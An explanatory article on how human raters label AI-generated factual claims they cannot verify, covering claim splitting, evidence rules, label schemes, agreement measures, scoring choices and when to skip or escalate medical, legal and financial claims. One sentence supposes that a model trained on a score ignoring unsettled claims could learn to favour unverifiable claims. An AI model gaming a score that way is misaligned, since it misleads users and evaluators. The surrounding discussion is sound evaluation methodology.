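# How human raters handle factual claims they cannot check, and when medical, legal and financial claims go to experts

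## What raters are asked to check in an AI answer

Raters are people paid to judge an AI system's answers. Developers use their judgements to train language models, compare models, and monitor how products perform after release. Raters' work covers style, format and factual accuracy. When checking facts, they often encounter claims about a drug, a filing deadline or a tax rule that they can't easily check.

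Many raters work for outside contractors. Google has used the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to evaluate answers from its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has a similar workforce of "AI trainers". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors, although that number is second-hand and gives only a rough idea of scale. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a freelance writer who has done such work describes assessing answers against benchmarks, writing difficult prompts, and trying to make a model break its own content rules, without ever learning whose model it was.

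Most of what follows depends on whether a rater is a generalist or a domain expert. A domain expert, such as a physician, a lawyer or a financial analyst, has professional training in the subject of the claim, unlike a generalist. A physician who rates an answer about tax law counts as a generalist for that task.

### An answer with five claims

Suppose that someone has hurt a knee at work and asks a chatbot what to do. The person takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and suspects that a faulty product caused the injury. The chatbot's answer (an invented one) makes five claims:

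- Ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril.
- The person may file a workers' compensation claim within two years.
- Early withdrawals from a US retirement account to pay large medical bills escape the penalty.
- The manufacturer is privately reviewing the product.
- The person should rest more.

The claims about the drugs, the deadline and the withdrawal are high-stakes, meaning that a false one could seriously harm someone's health, legal position or finances. All five claims may well appear in the same confident tone, so the wording does little to help a rater tell them apart.

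### From the answer to a score

AI answers rarely come as a list of separate claims, so a person or a program has to split them. An answer can be right about a deadline and wrong about a drug, and a single verdict on the whole answer wouldn't show which part was wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark from chatbot answers to questions about misleading social-media posts. They used a language model to split 170 answers into single statements, which produced an average of 11.3 claims per answer.

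Splitting can introduce errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a guest named John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds Smith opposing health care regulation might judge it false, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Under the paper's test, missing context matters if restoring it would change the verdict. The filing deadline in the knee answer is open to the same problem, because the claim on its own omits where the person works and when the two years begin.

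Before checking a claim, a rater also has to decide whether there is anything to check. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, define a factual claim as a statement that explicitly presents some verifiable fact, with enough detail to guide a search for evidence. An opinion can contain a factual claim, so a statement about a drug can still be checked if it begins with "I believe". They separate this question from whether a claim is worth checking, which they think depends too much on a rater's knowledge and politics to be a stable label. Other designs merge the two questions. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), raters first decided whether a claim was scientifically "check-worthy" and only then whether a reference document supported it.

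Niwa and colleagues then gave each claim to three raters to label. The raters read the question and the full answer and opened up to ten web pages in a fixed order, stopping as soon as one page settled the claim. They marked the claim as supported or refuted, or chose one of the labels for claims they could not settle, and recorded the page and passage they based any verdict on.

In Niwa and colleagues' scheme, three raters label each claim and a rule combines their labels into one. A verdict of supported or refuted overrides "not enough information", since the rater who gave the verdict had found a passage to justify it. Where supported and refuted conflict, the majority wins. This settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two further people discussed the rest, a step known as adjudication. The override makes sense when one rater has found a page that the others missed, but it also lets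 one rater who misread a page overrule two who rightly found nothing. As a check, two additional raters relabelled 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. These raters were given the passage that the original raters had used, so the check tested how people read evidence but not how they search for it.

A second calculation turns the claim labels into a score for the answer or the model. The usual score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Another is the share of answers with at least one error. If one of the five claims about the knee were false, the claim error rate would be 20%, but the whole answer would count as faulty. The two measures can change by quite different amounts. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.9% of the older GPT-4o model's claims were incorrect, and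 20.6% of its answers had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

Both measures miss some problems. A model can raise its precision by saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used motor racing and weather data because a complete list of the relevant facts exists for them, and the model with the highest precision covered only 46% of those facts. Precision also gives every claim the same weight. Only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected answered the user's question directly, so a model could do badly on those and still have a decent average.

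The result then has one of three uses. It may be used to train a model, in which case the exact formula matters a great deal. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined a training method that rewards a model partly according to S/(1+T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. At a fixed precision P = S/T, this equals PT/(1+T), which grows with T, so the model can raise its reward by making more claims at the same precision. True statements that are irrelevant to the question also count, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some.

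The result may also score a benchmark, as in the Japanese example, or monitor a product. Google told Engadget that its raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. OpenAI now tests its ChatGPT models on a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one. A language model with web access does the grading there, but human raters are still needed to check whether it is right.

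### True, or supported by the document

Raters may be asked whether a claim is true or whether a given document supports it. In easy cases the two questions have the same answer, but the answers can differ when the document doesn't mention the claim. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of answers about places, judges each claim twice, once for its source and once for its correctness. One of its examples is a neighbourhood name that is correct for the coordinates but appears nowhere in the briefing document. A rater with only the briefing would have to call that claim unsupported, and would need something like a map to tell that it is true.

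Many scoring systems keep only one of the two judgements. The evaluation that Amatya and colleagues studied gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which the search finds no support. When the researchers rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that answered at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

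A label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which evidence the rater was allowed to use, and often the date as well. Niwa and colleagues attached a reference date to every label because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. For the knee answer, a rater with only a leaflet about ibuprofen could say whether the leaflet supports the first claim. Whether the claim is true for this person is a larger question, and if the instructions don't specify which question to answer, the labels will be a mixture of answers to both.

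### Three reasons why a rater cannot check a claim

A rater may fail to settle a claim because there is no accessible evidence, because the rater has no time to find or read the evidence, or because the rater has the right page open but can't interpret it. These cases look the same on a finished form.

The manufacturer's private review is a case of missing evidence. If the review exists, the people who know about it have not published anything. More time would not help, and neither would a better-qualified rater using the same public web. The remaining options are to record the claim as unsettled or to get access to a new source, for instance by asking the manufacturer. Project rules also affect which sources raters can use. Niwa and colleagues did not let raters use pages that required a login or payment, so someone with a subscription may have been able to check some claims that their raters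 could not.

Shortage of time is different, because the evidence exists and the rater could understand it. Someone checking the retirement-account claim might need to follow several linked pages of official guidance, and a tight time limit per task (a common complaint among raters) could end the search halfway. The remedy is to allow more time or give the rater the relevant passage. A shortage of time is sometimes hard to separate from missing evidence. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files from their searches because reading documents of dozens of pages would have taken too much time and money, so their raters lacked any evidence found only in those files.

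When a rater lacks the training to judge a claim, more time is unlikely to help much. A generalist may find the official prescribing information for lisinopril within a minute and still not know how to apply it to someone with this injury, at this dose, with whatever other conditions the person has. The remedy is escalation, which means passing the claim to a more qualified checker, or matching raters to subjects from the start. The study of scientific claims took the second approach, filtering topics by field and assigning each field two raters with relevant expertise.

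It is hard to establish how often each reason applies. In the Japanese benchmark, 29.2% of all claims were labelled "not enough information". Only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no candidate page, and the average claim had more than nine, so an empty search was almost never the cause. But the figures don't distinguish pages that lacked the fact from pages that a rater skimmed or misunderstood. A project that treats all such labels as missing evidence will have no reason to pay for more time or expertise, even where these would have settled the claim.

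### Measuring how well people check

Agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same claim. Since two people would sometimes match by luck, researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does so for two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Amatya et al., two authors labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.50, which implies they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters.

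People disagree even about what counts as a factual claim. Ni and colleagues' two experts reached a kappa of 0.69 on political speeches and 0.58 on tweets about COVID-19. Agreement improved with practice among Metropolitansky and Larson's three raters, whose alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, with discussion of their disagreements in between.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, because people with the same gap in their training can make the same mistake. When they disagree, the agreement rate doesn't show who is wrong. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human raters matched the company's automated checker on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the checker tended to find more real errors than the people did. OpenAI was judging its own tool, but the example shows why an agreement rate needs a closer look before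 anyone treats the human labels as the truth.

Two further measures compare a checker with a trusted set of labels. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the checker marks as false, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims it marks as false. Neither is much use alone, since a checker who marked everything as false would detect every error. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate both, with "unsupported" in place of "false". Of 46 claims that a human rater considered unsupported, one model missed none and another missed one. Of 55 supported claims, the models wrongly flagged between 3 and 5, a false alarm rate of roughly 5% to 9%. These rates may not hold in ordinary use, because the sample had equal numbers of claims that one of the models had accepted and rejected.

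A comparison of a generalist with an expert would ideally use all these quantities, and the costs, for the same claims. The figures below are assumed, not measured, as is the 20% rate of false claims behind them.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Time per claim | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 60% | 10% | 3 minutes | $1 |
| Expert | 90% | left open | 6 minutes | $15 |

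Then 200 of 1,000 claims would be false. The generalist would miss 80 of them and mark 80 of the 800 true claims as false. The work would take 50 hours and cost $1,000. The expert would miss only 20 false claims, but would need 100 hours and cost $15,000. Throughput would fall from 20 claims judged per hour to 10.

The 20% share of false claims is close to one real figure and well above others. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues' raters could settle, 21% were false, but the questions came from circulating misinformation and some of the answers came from models as old as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chart shows 4.5% to 12.9% for ordinary ChatGPT use in 2025. At a lower rate, a larger share of the rater's flags would be mistaken. If only 5% of claims were false, the same generalist would catch 30 false claims in 1,000 and wrongly flag 95 true ones, so about three flags in four would be mistaken.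 The Japanese raters averaged three minutes per judgement, as assumed here, and each judgement cost $2.50, or $7.50 for a claim that three people judged.

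## How raters label claims they cannot verify

The label an unsettled claim receives depends partly on choices made before the rater sees it, such as how to split the answer, which websites count as evidence and how far to search. Niwa and colleagues published these choices for their Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, along with the raters' guidelines and the cost, so it is a useful case to follow from start to finish. Other projects would label some of the same claims differently.

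### Preparing the claims and the pages

Medicine and health made up the largest group, with 24 of the benchmark's 85 questions. Two language models, drawn at random from a pool of eleven, answered each question. A small model, Llama 3 8B, then processed the answers in five steps: it broke each sentence into single statements, filled in pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing links of time, cause or comparison, added background that the statement assumed, and checked that the result was concrete enough to verify.

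The last step did not fully work, since the raters later decided that no evidence could settle 175 of the 1,913 claims. They found another 20 unreadable, which the researchers removed from the dataset.

The researchers also fixed in advance which websites could settle a claim. Their list of 1,397 permitted domains has four groups:

- ministries, local governments, universities, companies and other organisations that Japan's domain registry has verified
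- members of the national newspaper association
- companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly in articles on politics, disasters and similar subjects

They left out blogging platforms, whose authors are often hard to identify, and two fact-checking sites, where a rater could have copied a verdict.

A list like this limits which publishers raters can use, which is a fairly weak guarantee that a page is right. It includes company websites, so a rater could judge a claim about a product by the manufacturer's own page. About a quarter of the pages that raters relied on came from company domains, and somewhat more came from the national government's domains.

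For each claim, a language model wrote one search query. The researchers took the top 30 results and kept up to ten from permitted domains as candidate pages. All three raters worked from the same candidate pages, which made their labels easier to compare, but a poor query would hurt the work of all three.

Each label's reference date is the day the researchers collected the pages, unless the claim names another date. For example, a claim about Japan's ¥1.1 million gift-tax exemption has the label "supported" as of 15 February 2026.

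### The five labels

The rater then chooses one of five labels for the claim:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the claim is correct.
- Refuted: the evidence shows that the claim is incorrect.
- Not enough information ("NotEnoughInfo" in the dataset): the claim asserts a fact, but the candidate pages do not settle it. One example in the guidelines gives the exact minute of a person's birth, and another relies on unnamed insiders for the existence of a secret agreement.
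- Unevaluable: the claim looks like an assertion, but nobody could verify it even in principle.
- Unclear: bad grammar or a splitting error has left no readable statement.

The unevaluable label has four subtypes. The first is claims that use a relative term without a standard, such as that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students. If the claim gives a figure, such as ¥22.2 billion, raters can check it in the usual way. The second is hypothetical claims, such as that the truth will come to light if an incident really occurred. The third is statements a model makes about itself, such as that it cannot provide details about individuals. The fourth is value judgements and norms, such as that the government should be more transparent.

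This last subtype causes a problem for high-stakes answers because it includes statements about what people should do and what is "recommended", and much medical, legal and financial advice takes that form. Read literally, the rule would make "you should stop taking lisinopril" unevaluable, so the accuracy score would leave out advice that could do serious harm. A project that deals with such advice would first need to turn it into a checkable claim, such as one about what clinical guidelines recommend for the patient's condition.

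The guidelines also have a special rule for claims that something has not happened. If none of the candidate pages reports the event, the rater marks the claim as supported, gives no link, and notes in a comment that the event did not appear. The guidelines give the example of a claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. Few web pages report that an agency did not announce something, so without the rule many true claims of this kind would count as unsettled.

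The rule is reasonable when the event would appear on the permitted sites, as an announcement by a government agency normally would. It is much riskier for a claim that nobody has ever reported liver damage from a certain supplement, because ten pages from a single search are weak evidence for that. The rule also makes the label sensitive to wording. If the candidate pages don't mention the manufacturer in the knee example, raters label the claim that it is privately reviewing the product "not enough information", but they would label a claim that it has not announced a recall "supported".

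### What the rater records

When a rater marks a claim as supported or refuted, they record the page and passage they based the verdict on, along with the time. They cannot rely on other pages that the page links to. If the evidence is in a table, the rater copies the column heading with the value, because a later reader could not interpret the number alone. For a refuted claim, the rater also marks the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the whole claim correct, so a second person reviewing it can see exactly what the rater thought was wrong and why.

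The guidelines require no evidence link for the label "Not enough information", though the entry template has a line for a page that left the claim undecided. An honest rater has to go through all the candidate pages before choosing this label, which makes it one of the slowest to give, but a careless rater can choose it after glancing at the first page. Projects could reduce this problem by asking raters to list the pages they read and briefly note what was missing from them.

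The three raters each labelled 1,952 claims, including some duplicates that the researchers later removed, and produced 5,856 annotations in 294 person-hours. Niwa and colleagues paid the outsourcing firm $14,632, or about $50 per hour of rating, but the raters themselves may have earned less.

The 559 claims that ended up as "not enough information" cost about $4,200 at the average of $7.50 per claim. They probably cost more, since raters could stop early only when a page settled the claim. The average of three minutes per annotation would be a tight limit for a full search, because it leaves 19 seconds for each of the average 9.4 candidate pages.

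### Labels for the knee answer

Under these guidelines, raters might label the five claims about the injured knee as follows. The labels for the claims about the drugs and the withdrawal assume that the candidate pages contain the warning and the limit described in the table.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril. | Refuted | The prescribing information warns about taking the two drugs together. |
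| The person may file a workers' compensation claim within two years. | Not enough information | Deadlines differ from place to place, and the person did not give a location. |
| Early withdrawals from a US retirement account to pay large medical bills escape the penalty. | Refuted | Official guidance exempts only part of the amount. |
| The manufacturer is privately reviewing the product. | Not enough information | No public page confirms or denies it. |
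| The person should rest more. | Unevaluable | It is a recommendation. |

Only the label for the manufacturer's review seems reliable. For the drugs, a rater might reasonably think that a warning about risks to some patients does not refute the word "safe", and choose "not enough information". The label for the filing deadline is even less reliable. If the first candidate page describes a place with a two-year limit, a rater could mark the claim as supported, stop there as instructed, and never see the page for a place with a different limit.

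### How other projects handle unsettled claims

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims that people created by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes in ways that made them false. Other raters then checked the claims against Wikipedia and were told to label a claim "not enough info" if no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute it.

Saying that something is absent from an entire encyclopedia is a very strong statement for a rater to make. The interface showed only the introductory sections of articles, and the instructions advised raters to spend no more than 2 to 3 minutes on a claim. Few people could establish such an absence in that time. In JSFactCheckBench the label is a weaker statement because it refers only to the ten or fewer pages that the rater received, and another person can check it by reading the same pages.

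Projects also differ in how much proof they require. Thorne and colleagues told their raters to be cautious and to keep their own knowledge out of the decision. In one of their examples, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence is a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. They wanted the label "not enough info", because a person can have two nationalities. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, let raters mark a claim as refuted if the sources made it very unlikely to be true. The sentence about Shakira could well meet that standard. Two projects can therefore report different shares of unsettled claims even if their raters interpret the same evidence in the same way.

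Datasets also differ in whether anyone checks that the evidence is sufficient. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) made this a separate step in AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 claims that journalists had already fact-checked. One rater broke the journalists' reasoning into questions, answered them from web sources, and gave a verdict. The search tool showed only documents from before the date of the claim, as far as Google could determine their dates. A new rater then saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a second verdict. If the verdicts differed, new raters repeated both steps. If they still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

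About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset went through the process twice. Even with a journalist's article as a guide, people often reached a different verdict from evidence that someone else had considered sufficient. Removing the most disputed claims probably also makes the dataset look easier than real fact-checking. Only 6% to 9% of the remaining claims have the label "not enough evidence", compared with 29.2% in JSFactCheckBench. Much of that gap may exist because journalists tend to choose claims they can check.

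Schlichtkrull and colleagues also added a label for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which applies to another 6% to 8% of their claims. It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omitting important context. JSFactCheckBench has no such label, so when sources disagree, its raters have to decide which one to believe or mark the claim as unsettled. A later reader cannot tell from an unsettled label whether the sources disagreed or did not address the claim.

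Sometimes the sources agree and the conflict is in the claim itself. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous claims, which are true on one reading and false on another, from unsubstantiated claims, which the evidence neither supports nor refutes. In its examples, the claim that the king of Cambodia has power is ambiguous because the evidence shows he has influence but no political power. The claim that nobody died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed is unsubstantiated because the evidence gives only the number of victims of the storm that brought the bridge down.

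The distinction matters because raters can often repair an ambiguous claim by rewriting it. In Staliūnaitė and Vlachos's data, "you can get held back in 7th grade" becomes true when "in certain countries" is added. Adding a place would likewise make the filing deadline in the knee answer checkable. Rewriting would not make the claim about the manufacturer's private review checkable, yet both claims receive "not enough information" in the table above. Raters find the distinction difficult, and some of the ambiguous claims in the study needed several rounds of revision before two people agreed.

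### Separating doubt from missing evidence

Raters may also choose "not enough information" when they have found relevant evidence but aren't sure that it is strong enough. The label then doesn't show whether the evidence was insufficient or the rater was unsure. Metropolitansky and Larson tried to separate the two. They gave four freelance raters, paid $15 to $20 an hour, sets of nine or ten news articles and a spreadsheet of claims from AI answers about the news. The spreadsheet had columns for the label, quotations, comments and uncertainty. A rater who leaned towards "supported" was to choose that label and enter "TRUE" under "Uncertain". The instructions stated that nobody would be penalised for this.

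The labels were similar to those of the other projects. One was for claims whose parts all had support, and another was for claims with at least one refuted part. The rest covered conflicting evidence, insufficient evidence and claims the rater didn't understand. The instructions stressed that a lack of evidence does not refute a claim. They also told raters to ignore what they already knew, so even the claim that Washington is the capital of the United States would count as insufficiently supported if the articles did not mention it.

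One of the researchers also labelled the claims, and Krippendorff's alpha across all five people was 0.49. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson point to a similar pattern in an earlier dataset, AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 for claims that raters felt certain about and 0.21 for the others. Raters therefore seem to have some sense of which claims are difficult, and a project could use their doubts to decide what to escalate. But an alpha of 0.68 means that people who all felt sure still disagreed considerably, so the absence of an uncertainty flag is weak evidence that a label is right.

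The choice of documents also mattered in this study. For 13% of the 560 claims, the nine or ten articles were not enough, and the researcher had to consult others from the full collection of 1,479. The researcher decided the final label for 19% of the claims, either for this reason, because there was no majority, or because the freelancers had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. This probably improved the labels, but almost a fifth of them rest on one person's judgement.

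### When one verdict overrides two

JSFactCheckBench lets one verdict, backed by a quoted passage, override two labels of "not enough information". Suppose one of the candidate pages settles a claim, and each of the three raters independently has a 60% chance of finding the passage and reading it correctly. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If the project required two raters to reach the verdict, the chance would be 64.8%.

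Now suppose that the pages do not settle the claim, and that each rater has a 5% chance of mistaking a passage for decisive evidence. With the override, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that two or more raters make one is 0.7%. With these numbers, the override gives more correct labels overall if the pages settle at least 32% of the claims.

Evidence from claims checked against Wikipedia suggests that missed passages are indeed the more common problem. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 23 teams built software to check claims from the FEVER dataset. Volunteers then reviewed the evidence the software had found for 618 claims. They concluded that 87 claims labeled "not enough info" should have been labeled supported or refuted, and that only 3 claims labeled supported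 or refuted had the wrong label.

The ratio of 87 to 3 probably exaggerates the difference. Thorne and colleagues favored claims that many of the programs had got wrong, and a program that found evidence the raters had missed would have counted as wrong. The volunteers were also looking at newly found passages, so the exercise was better suited to detecting missed evidence than misread evidence. Still, the original raters seem to have read well. In a separate comparison with more thorough raters who had no suggested time limit, 95% of the sentences that ordinary raters had chosen as evidence were valid, though they had found only 72% of all the valid sentences. The 72% may understate their success, because one valid sentence is usually enough for a verdict, and a thorough rater could list many more, such as the 34 listed for the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor.

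Those claims were short, and the evidence was written for a general audience. It is less clear that the override suits claims about drugs or statutes, because a rater can easily find the right page and misunderstand it. If the chance of mistaking a passage for decisive evidence rose from 5% to 20% in the example above, the override would produce an unwarranted verdict for 49% of the claims that the pages don't settle. It would then be worthwhile only if the pages settled at least 57% of all claims.

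The rule can also fail when a rater stops too early. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos asked people to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get. The passage they received goes on to mention platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond awards. Yet 15% of the corrections gave platinum as the highest award and another 6% gave multi-platinum, apparently because people stopped reading once they had enough to reject the original claim. They were right to reject it, but the same habit could have led them to accept a claim that platinum is the highest award. JSFactCheckBench has its raters stop at the first page that settles the claim, so a rater who stops too soon could override two others who read on and found later pages that made the matter less clear.

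The argument for the override doesn't apply to claims that something has not happened, because a rater can mark such a claim as supported without quoting any passage. That label then overrides two labels of "not enough information", although all three raters may have read the same pages and found nothing. They may differ only in whether they remembered the special rule for these claims.

By contrast, a claim is labelled unevaluable only if all three raters choose that label. Otherwise the rule ignores any unevaluable votes, so if two raters consider a statement a value judgement and the third chooses "not enough information", the result is "not enough information". All three raters therefore agreed on each of the 175 unevaluable claims, and some of the 559 "not enough information" claims may be opinions.

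A project could keep most of the override's benefit and remove some of its errors by borrowing the second step of AVeriTeC. Whenever one rater gives a verdict and the other two find nothing, a fourth person would read the quoted passage and decide whether it settles the claim. This would catch many misread passages but miss cases where another page would change the verdict, so for conditional claims such as the filing deadline, the fourth person should see all the candidate pages.

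### What unsettled claims do to a score

Once the labels are final, someone has to decide how to count the unsettled claims. JSFactCheckBench has 929 supported claims, 250 refuted ones and 559 with not enough information. Leaving out the unevaluable claims, there are three obvious ways to calculate the accuracy of the AI answers:

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
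| Drop them | 929 / 1,179 | 78.8% |
| Count them as wrong | 929 / 1,738 | 53.5% |
| Count them as right | 1,488 / 1,738 | 85.6% |

The answers and labels are the same in each row, so the 32-point difference between the lowest and highest figures comes only from the scoring rule. The scoring rule can also change which model scores higher. For example, out of 100 claims, model A might have 60 supported, 10 refuted and 30 unsettled, while model B has 70 supported, 20 refuted and 10 unsettled. Model A scores higher (86% to 78%) if the project drops unsettled claims, but lower (60% to 70%) if it counts them as wrong.

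Counting unsettled claims as wrong makes sense when the task is to stay within a given document, so Metropolitansky and Larson merged "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" into a single category for their final scores. As a measure of truth, though, this rule is too harsh on true statements that are poorly documented. Dropping unsettled claims is too lenient on false ones. A model could invent a private review by a manufacturer without lowering its score, and if developers trained it on that score, it might learn to prefer claims that nobody can check.

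If the verdicts of supported and refuted are correct, and every unsettled claim is in fact either true or false, then the real accuracy lies somewhere between 53.5% and 85.6%. Where exactly depends on q, the share of unsettled claims that are true:

accuracy = (929 + 559q) / 1,738

Dropping the unsettled claims assumes that they are true as often as the settled ones, which would make q about 0.79. The real value may well be lower, because a detail that a model made up often can't be confirmed or refuted on the web. In the recheck by Thorne and colleagues, 87 claims moved out of "not enough info", of which 44 were supported and 43 refuted. By comparison, 73% of the claims that raters could settle in FEVER's training data were supported. These figures may not apply to AI answers, because people wrote the claims for the dataset and the recheck favoured difficult ones. But if half of the unsettled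 claims in JSFactCheckBench were true, the accuracy would be about 70%, nine points lower than the figure that ignores them.

A project could estimate q by checking a random sample of the unsettled claims more thoroughly, with more time, better sources or an expert. With a sample of 100 claims, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which would narrow the range for overall accuracy from 32 points to about 6. Some of the sampled claims would remain unsettled, and each would widen the range again.

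## What raters are told to do when they lack the knowledge

A project can correct a score later with a sample of expert checks, but it also needs a rule for what raters should do when they lack the knowledge to judge a claim. If a generalist can't apply the prescribing information for lisinopril to the person with the injured knee, the label "not enough information" would be misleading, because a reader with medical training may be able to settle the claim from the same page. None of the five labels that Niwa and colleagues used fits this situation.

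Instructions for such cases take four main forms, and some projects combine them.

| Instruction | What enters the dataset | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Research the subject | A verdict based on what the rater found and understood in the time allowed | Any sign of how well the rater understood it |
| Skip the task | Nothing, or a record of the skip | The claims that raters find hard |
| Rate the parts you understand and add a note | Scores for some aspects of the answer, plus a remark | A judgement of the specialist part |
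| Pass the task to someone qualified | A later verdict from a better-informed checker | Time, money, and any claim whose difficulty the rater didn't notice |

### Research the subject

Google's instructions for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, relied on raters doing quick research. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with six contract workers. The workers came from outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

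Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", but did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as verifiably incorrect but minor for that question.

That approach is sensible for a film date, but it could lead to serious errors with a drug dose, where a single number may be the whole point of the answer. Raters did see such questions, and another example in the instructions discussed evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosages of lisinopril.

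Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of its ways to promote accuracy. Many individual tasks may have been about those other attributes, but the guidelines also told raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, so accuracy was part of at least some of the work. The workers said they didn't know where their feedback went, which would have made it hard to judge how careful to be.

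A verdict based on a rater's quick research looks the same in the dataset as one from a pharmacist. A project can reduce this problem by asking raters which passage they based each verdict on, as Niwa and colleagues did, or how familiar they were with the subject before searching.

Some published instructions let raters either research an unfamiliar topic or skip the task. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks raters which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Raters who don't know the topic should "do some light research" or "feel free to skip the task". The document's example is a request for a conversation between two Harry Potter characters the rater has never heard of. Lambert derived part of the document from OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings.

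These instructions suit a dialogue between fictional characters better than a medical question. Lambert defines the more helpful answer as the one the rater personally finds more useful, and the listed faults don't include factual errors. A rater who can't tell which of two doses is correct may well choose a 4 or a 5, which stand for a tie with a slight preference. Anyone who later uses the data will take that score to mean the answers were about equally good, when one of them may have been dangerous.

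### Skip the task

*UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in Urdu, gives a more precise rule. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), raters verified the answers to the questions and had to choose "unsure / skip" instead of guessing confidently in any of these cases:

- about a minute of searching did not resolve the answer
- two or more options still seemed equally plausible after verification
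- the question required specialist context that the rater could not quickly acquire, such as obscure regional history or fine points of Islamic jurisprudence

Two raters worked on each question, and the researchers dropped it if either of them chose to skip.

Raters may skip items even when they are given the correct answer. *RouterWorld* (2026), a study of systems that choose which language model should handle a request, had people compare model answers with a reference answer. They needed less knowledge of the subject because they didn't have to verify the reference. They still skipped entries they couldn't judge confidently, such as long pieces of code that someone would have to run. The study used their labels to test an automated checker, so the skipped entries gave no evidence of how well the checker handled such code.

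Skipping is a reasonable way to protect the quality of labels, because a confident guess could put a wrong answer into the benchmark's answer key. But it also makes the benchmark easier and less specialised, especially if one skip is enough to remove a question. If half the questions are ordinary and half are specialist, and each of two raters independently skips 5% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the specialist ones, both raters would answer about 90% of the ordinary questions but only 25% of the specialist ones. Keeping only the questions both raters answered would reduce the specialist share of the benchmark from 50% to about 22%.

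The loss matters even more when the aim is to estimate how often a system is wrong. Suppose a project collects 1,000 medical answers and raters skip half of them. Of the 500 answers they rate, 50 (10%) contain an error, and of the 500 they skip, 150 (30%) do. The project would report an error rate of 10%, although the true rate is 20%.

The raters in this example made no mistakes. The reported rate is wrong only because the answers they felt able to judge were not typical of the whole set. In general,

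true rate − reported rate = s × (e_s − e_r)

where s is the share of answers that raters skip, e_s is the error rate among skipped answers and e_r is the error rate among rated ones. Here the gap is 0.5 × (30% − 10%), or ten percentage points. Collecting 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would make the reported figure look more precise but leave the gap as it was.

The gap disappears if skipped and rated answers are equally likely to be wrong, and it reverses if skipped answers are less likely to be wrong, as might happen if raters skip many dense but correct answers. But obscure questions are probably harder for both the model and the rater, so it would be unwise to assume that skips are harmless.

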